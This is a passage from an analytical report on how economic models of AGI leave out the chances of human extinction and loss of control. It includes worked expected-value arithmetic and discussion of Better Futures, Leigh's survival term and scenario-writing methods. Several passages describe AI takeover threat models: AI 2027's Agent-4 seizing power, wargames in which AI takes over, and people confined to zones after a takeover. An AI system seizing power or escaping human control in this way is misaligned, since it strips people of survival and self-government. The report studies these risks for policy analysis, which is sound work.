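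### A test for when the omission matters

Suppose a planner has to choose between several plans. The expected value of plan a is

W(a) = p(a) · V(a) + (1 − p(a)) · D

This applies the earlier identity to a choice. If the planner picks option a, humanity survives with probability p(a). The value of the future is V(a) if humanity survives and D if it doesn't.

If plans a and b give humanity the same chance of survival, p, and D is the same for both, then

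W(a) − W(b) = p · (V(a) − V(b))

The plan with the higher V is therefore better, as long as humanity has any chance of surviving. The earlier choice between a negative income tax and shares for every citizen is an example.

If the plans affect p, ranking them by V alone can pick the wrong one. In this example D is zero:

| Plan | Value if people survive | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
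| Fast | 100 | 85% | 85 |
| Slower | 92 | 95% | 87.4 |

An economist who assumes that humans survive would choose the fast plan, which is 8 points ahead under that assumption. Including the risk of extinction puts the slower plan 2.4 points ahead.

Counting the risk of extinction doesn't always make the slower plan better. When D is zero, the slower plan wins only if its chance of survival is at least 8.7% higher in relative terms, because 100/92 is about 1.087. If the chances were 98% for the fast plan and 99% for the slower one, the fast plan would win by 98 to 91.1, and leaving out extinction would not change the choice.

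These thresholds assume that V measures welfare. If 100 and 92 are instead incomes in thousands of dollars, the logarithmic measure used for the Dallas Fed's chart gives a welfare of 4.61 for the fast plan and 4.52 for the slower one. The slower plan then needs only a 1.8% higher chance of survival to match the fast plan. An economist who ranks plans by GDP may underestimate how often leaving out extinction changes the best plan.

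If D is above 24, the fast plan is again the better choice, because failure is less bad. A planner might use such a value if they take "not surviving" to mean a takeover that leaves people in comfortable zones, but probably not if they expect everyone to die.

Even a plan that has no effect on p can look better than it is if people pay for it before the danger arrives. Suppose a programme costs 9 today and adds 10 to the value of the future if people survive. It is worthwhile if the chance of survival is 95%, but not if the chance is 85%. Anyone who assumes survival would approve it in both cases.

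Assuming that humans survive can also bias a model against safety. Restrepo suggests, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, that computing power could be used to reduce existential risks. In his economy, moving 5% of the computers from production to this work eventually lowers output by about 5%. If output would otherwise be 100, and the move reduces the chance of extinction from 10% to 4%, expected output rises from 90 to 91.2. But a planner who maximised current output and assumed survival would use no computers for safety.

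### Which policies affect the chance of survival

Nobody has measured how much any economic policy changes the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers can still ask whether a policy changes how fast companies build more capable systems, how carefully they test them, or how hard they race each other.

| Policy | Possible effect on survival | Can a planner rank it by V alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Very small | Almost always |
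| Unemployment insurance and income support | Small and indirect | Usually |
| Taxes on capital | Slower growth, or investment moving abroad | Not if the tax is heavy |
| Taxes on automation | Less money for AI companies, or more chips left for research | Probably not |
| Subsidies and faster permits for AI | Faster development, or a longer lead for one developer | No |
| Limits on the pace of development or deployment | More time to test, or a rival catching up | No |

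Anthropic gives the example of coders and call-centre staff who retrain as electricians or nurses. Retraining changes how they earn a living, but not how AI companies test their models. A very large retraining scheme might produce enough electricians to speed up data centre construction, but that effect would be tiny compared with the uncertainty about everything else.

This is a good defence of Anthropic's economic model. Korinek and colleagues say that reasonable responses to AI range "from worker retraining to new forms of insurance and income support". These are all in the first two rows, so a government could compare them without knowing the chance of survival.

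The same defence applies to the negative income tax at the centre of Jacobs and Imas's strategy. But the strategy also includes "targeted industrial policy", which almost certainly passes the test if it subsidises care homes and fails if it subsidises training larger AI models.

Taxes on capital are harder to classify. Trammell and Patel count slower growth as a cost of their tax, but if it also gives people more time to make AI safe, it is partly a benefit. Suppose a tax lowers V from 100 to 97 but raises the chance of survival from 90% to 93%. Expected value then rises from 90 to 90.2.

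In a note added after publication, they describe a tax that avoids this cost. In a simple economy where output is proportional to capital, a flat tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving if the revenue is paid back to everyone in equal amounts. They warn that the case is less simple if large investors earn higher returns. Such a tax leaves growth unchanged, so it can't provide more time for work on safety. An economist who assumes survival would see the unchanged growth only as an advantage over a tax on capital.

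A capital tax could also make people less safe. If one country adopts it alone, investors may build their data centres in a country that tests AI less carefully. But Trammell and Patel are writing about a fully automated world, where the most dangerous period may already be over. In that case the tax would hardly affect survival, and leaving out extinction would do little harm to their advice.

Their essay mentions another policy that clearly needs the full test. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, has proposed that the countries leading in AI merge their efforts into a few huge companies, or even one. Anyone could buy shares in these companies, and governments would regulate them like utilities. Trammell and Patel mention this as an extreme way to let small investors share the returns. But a study of inequality alone would not capture two other effects. Merging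 the competitors would reduce the pressure to race, which could raise the chance of survival, and it would concentrate power, which could lower people's influence.

Anthropic has published a list of possible economic policies, which it says are not necessarily its own positions. For a moderate acceleration in AI, the list includes taxes on automation, intended to offset harm to displaced workers. If these taxes leave less money for training new models, they might also reduce the risk of extinction, and the best tax would then be higher than the harm to workers alone would justify. But companies that sell less AI also have more chips free for research, so the tax might speed up the most dangerous work. A limit on the largest training runs would affect that work more directly.

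The same list includes faster permits for AI infrastructure, which would probably speed up AI but could also help a careful developer stay ahead of a careless one. In *AI 2027*, the committee feels pressed to continue partly because its lead is only two months. A longer lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety work, so a government that offers subsidies to extend a developer's lead should attach conditions.

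### How assuming survival changes the odds of fast progress

Assuming survival can also lead a planner to misjudge how likely each future is. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, but people have an 80% chance of surviving fast progress and a 99% chance of surviving slow progress.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that people survive it | 80% | 99% |
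| Probability that it happens and people survive | 40% | 49.5% |
| Share of the futures in which people survive | 44.7% | 55.3% |

People survive in 89.5% of all futures, and 40% of all futures have both fast progress and survival. Anyone who looks only at futures in which people survive should therefore give fast progress a weight of about 45% (40/89.5), although its probability across all futures is 50%.

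Both figures are correct. A pension fund that cares only about paying living pensioners should use 45%. A government deciding whether to prepare for dangerous AI should use 50%, because the 45% figure excludes the futures the government wants to prevent.

Mixing the two figures leads to errors. Suppose average income will be 300 after fast progress and 150 after slow progress. The average across futures in which people survive is 217. An economist who assumed survival but forgot to change the weights would give the rich, dangerous future too much weight and get 225. Counting income as zero after extinction gives 194.

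The shift is larger when the fast future is more dangerous. If people had only a 50% chance of surviving it, its weight would fall to about 34%. The shift also depends on the starting probability. About 10% of the people Anthropic surveyed gave answers in line with its extreme scenario. If a planner treated this share as the scenario's probability and used the survival chances above, the scenario's weight would fall only from 10% to 8.2%.

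Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so this mistake can arise only when readers add their own. They suggest comparing the extreme scenario with other accounts of very fast growth, including *AI 2027*. A reader who finds the growth in that story plausible should also consider its dangers before judging how likely people are to survive to enjoy the growth.

### MacAskill's case for improving the futures in which people survive

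An author can also study only the futures in which people survive, say so, and have a good reason for it. In August 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill launched *Better Futures*, a series of essays published by the research organisation Forethought. He argues that people who care about the distant future should work much harder on making it good, as well as on making sure that humanity has one. He wrote that "there's more at stake when it comes to flourishing" in the series' announcement, Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*

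Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Trammell, sets out the arithmetic:

value of the future ≈ S · F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best realistically possible future. This is the formula for W(a) with D set to roughly zero. Trammell published his essay with Patel four months later, so he had already thought about how to include extinction when they left it out.

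S differs from p, the chance that humanity survives. MacAskill and Trammell think that if a pandemic killed every human but left other animals alive, another intelligent species would more likely than not evolve, and they could count that future as Surviving. But if people lived on under a regime that permanently destroyed nearly all the value of the future, that would count as not Surviving. F also includes part of what the influence condition covers, since the quality of the future depends on who controls it.

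#### Checking the figures

MacAskill and Trammell suggest, as an illustration, that S is 80% and F is 10%, which makes the future worth 8% of the best one. Raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to this value, eight times the 0.1 points added by raising S by the same amount.

They prefer to compare equal percentage cuts in what is missing. The shortfall in F is 90 percentage points, and removing 1% of it raises F by 0.9 points. The shortfall in S is 20 points, and removing 1% of that raises S by 0.2 points. The ratio of the benefits is

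S · (1 − F) / (F · (1 − S)) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36

Both figures are correct, but the ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. The first four rows below use figures from the essay, and the last two apply the same formula to views its authors don't hold.

| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Benefit of improving F, relative to S |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
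| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 |

(The essay's own table gives gains that are both 100 times too large in the 99% row, but this doesn't affect the ratio.)

The argument therefore depends on believing that catastrophe is fairly unlikely and that an ordinary surviving future would fall far short of the best one. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous world would be close to the best possible future should put survival first, and so should someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

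#### Which worlds a safety programme saves

MacAskill and Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because the worlds most at risk may also be the ones with worse futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19% in a well-run world and 1% in a badly run one, so the average is 10%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in a well-run world and 38% in a badly run one. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is therefore a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The future they save has an average flourishing of only 1.9%, about a fifth of the overall average.

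The effect can go the other way if the more dangerous future is also the richer one. In the earlier example with fast and slow progress, suppose a safety programme removes the same fraction of the risk in both futures. About 95% of the catastrophes it prevents would happen after fast progress, where income is 300. The average income in the futures it saves is therefore 293, compared with 217 across all futures in which people survive. An economist who valued the programme using 217 would underestimate its benefit by about a quarter.

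Forethought mentions a similar exception. If each computer can be made to do far more than people now expect, AI will be more dangerous, but the future could also be more valuable. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, though they call this debatable. Whether fast progress tends to come with bad government probably matters for economic policy, but growth models don't address it.

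#### Neglect and tractability

A larger problem can be a worse one to work on if it is less neglected or harder to make progress on, so MacAskill and Trammell consider those factors too. They guess that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They say that neglect and difficulty roughly cancel out.

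Multiplying the three estimates gives a value for work on flourishing that is between 10 and 1,000 times that of work on survival. But MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark". Their caution makes sense because they are least sure about how hard the work is, and they say that if their case fails, it probably fails there.

They give several reasons to expect slow progress. One country or company can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on controlling AI, but fair rules for using space need many governments to agree. People may also oppose changes that help future generations but make their own lives worse. Some of the problems will arise only after AI becomes very capable, when AI systems can do much of the work and early plans may be out of date.

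Timing is also a serious objection. The essay says that work on these neglected problems looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away, since a new field takes years to produce results. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, a project that takes several years to start may be too late.

MacAskill and Trammell counter that problems rarely differ enormously in how hard they are. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem. For a problem ten times harder, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. They think problems this hard are uncommon unless a solution is impossible in theory or nobody has any idea where to start. They also remember being sceptical about early work on AI takeover, a problem that dozens of organisations now work on.

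MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that the case "stands or falls" with how convincing the specific actions are. One candidate is preventing military coups that use AI, which few people work on although many worry about autocracy. Another is choosing an AI system's goals so that the future would still be fairly good if the system took power from people. In the earlier test, this would raise D. A planner who assumes survival or treats D as fixed would see no benefit from it.

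According to the argument about neglect, people don't want to die, so they should pay more to reduce the danger as they come to understand it. Using the same value of a life as Jones, the essay finds that removing a 0.1% risk to everyone in the US is worth over $1 trillion. Far fewer people have a personal reason to care about how humanity uses distant galaxies.

This argument is persuasive about philanthropists who already fund AI safety, but among economists who study AGI, the neglected factor is survival. The four works at the top of the first table all consider how good the future will be if people survive, and none estimates how a policy would change the chance of survival.

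*Better Futures* also gives little support to models that measure the future by its output. MacAskill and Trammell are interested in who holds power, what goals AI systems have and whether society can still correct its mistakes. An economist who accepted their argument would still assume that people survive but would stop assuming that they go on governing, because much of the possible improvement lies in governance.

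## How to write survival and influence into a model or scenario

Adding survival to an economic model takes only one extra term. Andrew Leigh, an economist and an assistant minister in the Australian government, showed how in a May 2026 lecture that the Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*.

### A term for survival

Leigh starts from the standard measure of social welfare, which adds up people's well-being over time and gives later years less weight. He multiplies each year's well-being by a survival term:

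W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt

Here u(cₜ) is the well-being people get from consuming cₜ in year t, ρ is the discount rate, and E means the average over all possible futures. Sₜ equals 1 while humanity is alive and 0 after extinction. A war or recession lowers cₜ temporarily, but extinction sets Sₜ to 0 permanently, so later years add nothing to the sum.

The term covers only the survival condition. In the Centre for Future Generations' takeover story, S is still 1 for the people in the safe zones. An author could add a second switch, Iₜ, which equals 1 while people own, decide and govern. When Iₜ is 0, people consume whatever the new rulers allow them. An author who values self-government for its own sake would also lower u when Iₜ is 0.

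In Leigh's account, the probability of extinction rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the capacity to defend against it. For AI, A includes more powerful and more autonomous models, while D includes alignment research, testing, monitoring and institutions willing to slow deployment. Leigh expects A to grow too fast because companies profit from capability, while much of the benefit of safety goes to their rivals and to future generations. Countries also hope that others will pay for protection.

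He doesn't give a formula, but a simple one shows how this could work in a model. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.5% × A/D, and A and D both start at 1. If A doubles every year and D grows by 50%, the hazard reaches 1.2% after three years. If D also doubles every year, the hazard stays at 0.5%, however capable AI becomes. Most growth models already have something like A, because more capable AI raises output, but they have nothing like D.

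Leigh wants governments to track "survivability" as well as output, and to treat safeguards as investment in what he calls survival capital. He says a society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made a much less impressive bargain than it appears from the national accounts. On the logarithmic measure used earlier for the Dallas Fed's chart, doubling an income of $100,000 is worth doubling the risk only if the risk starts below about 12%. A government would therefore have to track the level of the risk, because its growth rate alone would be little help in judging the bargain.

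One government already publishes a number of this kind. British officials discount future costs and benefits at 3.5% a year, and the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* shows how they get there:

0.5% for impatience + 1.0% for catastrophic risk + 1.0 × 2.0% for growth = 3.5%

This has the same form as the saving rule for interest rates, with catastrophic risk in place of the extinction hazard. The 1.0% for catastrophic risk lowers the present value of £100 received in 30 years from about £48 to £36. The UK government describes the 1.0% as an allowance for unpredictable "catastrophic" and "systemic" risks that appraisals normally leave out. It could cover natural disasters, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk.

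The British method works for projects that don't affect the risk of catastrophe, such as a bridge or a hospital. It fails for a policy that reduces that risk, because it holds the 1.0% fixed. Evaluating such a policy requires Leigh's version, in which S can change.

### Anthropic's extreme scenario with the danger included

Jack Clark of Anthropic praised Leigh's lecture in his newsletter, Import AI, and wrote that society must get better at pricing such risks. Clark also "provided direction throughout" on the economic scenarios that Anthropic released four months later, which do not include a price for these risks.

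Adding survival to a scenario is straightforward. The arithmetic below is mine, not Anthropic's, and I chose the risks for illustration. In the extreme scenario, US GDP in 2030 is $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. Workers receive $20.1 trillion and owners of capital $24.3 trillion.

Suppose there is a constant extinction hazard for the three years from the start of 2027, so that people are alive at the start of 2030 with probability p. If they are alive, they still control the income from capital with probability q. If they lose control of it, they keep their wages, since this economy still needs manual workers. People's expected income, in trillions of dollars, is then

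p · (20.1 + q · 24.3)

| Yearly extinction hazard | Chance of survival to 2030 | People certain to keep control | 80% chance of control | 50% chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $44.4 trillion | $39.5 trillion | $32.2 trillion |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | $44.3 trillion | $39.4 trillion | $32.1 trillion |
| 1% | 97.0% | $43.1 trillion | $38.4 trillion | $31.3 trillion |
| 5% | 85.7% | $38.1 trillion | $33.9 trillion | $27.6 trillion |

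Anthropic's conditional forecast is the $44.4 trillion at the top. A hazard of 1% a year lowers it by only $1.3 trillion, while losing control has a much larger effect. If people have only an even chance of keeping the income from capital, they can expect less than they would have had without AI, even if nobody dies.

Anthropic's figures for the labour share, wages and unemployment don't change, because they describe the economy in the futures where people survive. But the claim that society ends up far wealthier depends on p and q, and so does the ranking of the scenarios. Anthropic's substantial scenario has a GDP of $36.3 trillion, and if it carried no danger, it would rank above the extreme scenario in five of the table's twelve cases.

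Expected income counts a death only as lost income. Using the logarithmic measure of well-being again, with death at zero, improves Leigh's calculation. For 340 million people, GDP per person is about $131,000 in the extreme scenario and $99,000 without AI, which gives well-being of 4.87 and 4.59. If the danger passes in 2030 and the difference in income lasts, the gain is worth a total extinction risk of up to 5.8%. If the danger never passes, the acceptable hazard is far lower.

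| Assumptions | Highest acceptable hazard per year |
|---|---|
| The danger lasts three years | 2.0% |
| The danger lasts forever, incomes stop growing in 2030, discount rate of 2% | 0.12% |
| The same, with a discount rate of 0.5% | 0.03% |
| The danger lasts forever, incomes keep growing at their 2030 rates, discount rate of 2% | 1.4% |

These figures assume that a world without AI is safe and that people keep control. They also use average income, which hides the office workers' losses. The last row has incomes growing by 15% a year forever, which nobody expects.

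A hazard of 1% a year would therefore be acceptable for three years, but not forever unless the boom also lasted forever. How long the danger lasts may be the most important missing number for deciding whether to aim for this scenario.

### Invented probabilities and break-even values

Critics can fairly object that numbers such as 1% and 80% are guesses that look like knowledge. Leigh accepts part of this. Insurers know from long records that a house has about a 1 in 300 chance of catching fire each year, but nobody has a similar record of extinctions. The estimate a government uses may be much lower than the true risk. He concludes that uncertainty is a reason for more prevention, since nobody can learn from a fatal mistake. A finance ministry still couldn't use this argument to decide how much to spend.

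A range conveys uncertainty about the risk better than a single figure. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is about 3.1%, although the true risk is most likely 0.1%. A planner who has to decide today should still use the average, as in Jones's model, but needs the range to work out how valuable it would be to learn which case is true.

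Break-even values avoid most of the problem. An economist can write that the extreme scenario is worth a total extinction risk of up to 5.8% without estimating the actual risk. Readers can compare that figure with their own estimate or with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. A reader who thinks the risk is 0.5% and one who thinks it is 20% can both draw a conclusion without accepting the economist's guess.

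A break-even value can look more objective than it is. The values in the table above range from 0.03% to 2.0%, even though the evidence about AI is the same for all of them. An author should publish several values and explain why they differ.

Break-even values also help institutions that can't publish a probability. A central bank could say how large a risk would cancel the benefits of faster growth without saying how large it thinks the risk is. If it announced a 2% chance of extinction from AI, it would cause alarm and might be asked what it planned to do. The Dallas Fed caused a stir with a line that gave no number. The British allowance for catastrophe has attracted little attention, partly because it is general. I think a break-even value is the best option for most official forecasters. AI companies have less excuse for giving only a break-even value, because their senior staff already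 give their own probabilities in public.

### Choosing which futures to describe

Scenario writers have to decide which futures to include. Many do this by combining the possible answers to several open questions, as the Centre for Future Generations did with its nine.

A planner who considers uncertainties in combination can see things they would miss by taking each one separately. For example, a later AGI might be better if alignment is hard, because researchers need the time, but an earlier one might be better if alignment is easy, because people would get the benefits sooner.

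The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. They had five sets of factors and 486 combinations, so they mostly examined the factors one at a time. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts how likely the different values were and used a computer to find four clusters. This makes the choice of combinations less arbitrary, but the clusters will be wrong if the experts are wrong about AI.

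*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five scenarios. It leaves out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. This rule is also useful for scenarios about human survival, because nobody can test whether a treaty is necessary for survival using a scenario that already includes it.

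None of these methods guarantees that an author will consider a future without people. It is better to treat survival and influence as results. If an author instead makes survival one of the uncertainties, with the values yes and no, no policy in the exercise can affect it. For each combination, the author writes down who is alive at the end, who governs, and which earlier events led to that. If people are alive and in charge in every case, the author should explain what protected them in the most dangerous case.

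The explanation should also hold after the scenario ends. If a scenario ends happily in 2040 with the extinction hazard reduced to 1% a year, and the hazard stays there, the chance of extinction within a century is 63%, so the plan has only postponed the danger. If the hazard instead starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the total risk never exceeds about 13%, however long humanity lasts.

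### Writing the scenario in which a policy works

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, asked anyone proposing a policy to test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that nobody has an obvious reason to act differently.

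One of the AI Futures Project's examples is retraining, which seems natural because governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation. In a story where AI does all office work, the writer has to say which jobs people retrain for, how many there are, and how long it takes AI researchers to automate those as well. Another example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't help much when the committee in *AI 2027* votes on Agent-4, because if the system seizes power there may be no court left to hear the case.

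The test is especially good at showing whether a scenario meets the influence condition. Suppose a scenario provides a basic income in an economy that no longer needs workers. The story is easy to write up to the first payment. Ten years later, machines do the policing, the owners of AI want to pay less tax, and a minister proposes halving the payment. The writer now has to explain who stops the minister and why they still have the power to do so. A good answer might be a court whose orders the police machines follow, or shares that the government can't easily confiscate. Without an answer, the plan depends on the owners' generosity.

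Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good, because a skilled writer can make almost any policy work in one story. The AI Futures Project admits that writers may become too attached to a detailed story and too confident in it. One reader objected that a world in equilibrium may be a poor prediction because governments often ignore their own interests, and cited US tariffs as an example. That objection seems right about individual leaders, but it counts even more against a plan that relies on everyone behaving well.

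AI Futures Project applied its own test to a plan for the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* introduces the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". While writing the story, the team had the two countries agree to a pause, then noticed that the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it, and that work is now one of their priorities.

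They also gave probabilities, which they hadn't done for the endings of *AI 2027*. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they see a 5 to 20% chance that something like the plan happens, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. The chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe is therefore about 4 to 17%. Someone who read only the story would probably guess a much higher figure.

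Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group has also run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the US and China already interested in such a deal, and these went much better on average. In one failure, governments limited computing power but didn't require companies to share their research. Safety work stalled for years, a new US administration lifted the limits, and AI took over. In another game, the AI was aligned and everyone survived, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader, and almost nobody kept any influence.

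These games help an author find futures they would otherwise miss. They are poor evidence of how likely each future is, because the person playing the AI often decides whether it is aligned.

Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, criticised it for "selective optimism". He thought readers couldn't tell which events the authors were recommending and which they had included for realism, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One of the authors pointed to a supplement that separates the two. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the US government never simply takes over the AI companies, and asked the authors to at least list their political assumptions.

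### A disclosure statement

Such a list can be short. It should answer the five questions from the start of the report and appear beside the main result, where people who read only the headline figure will see it. A study of retraining needs a sentence or two, since retraining barely affects the risk of extinction. A model of very fast AI progress needs more. For Anthropic's extreme scenario, the statement could read as follows (the wording and the break-even figure are mine):

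> Everyone in this scenario is alive in 2030. Households own the machines and receive the income from them, and a government that answers to people can tax that income. We leave out human extinction, loss of control over AI and political conflict, and we have not estimated how likely they are. Our figures for growth, wages and unemployment apply only if none of them happens. The fast AI progress in this scenario may make these events more likely, and so may policies that speed it up. If the danger ended in 2030 and people kept control, the extra income would justify a total extinction risk of at most about 6%. If the danger lasted longer, the acceptable yearly risk could be well under 1%.
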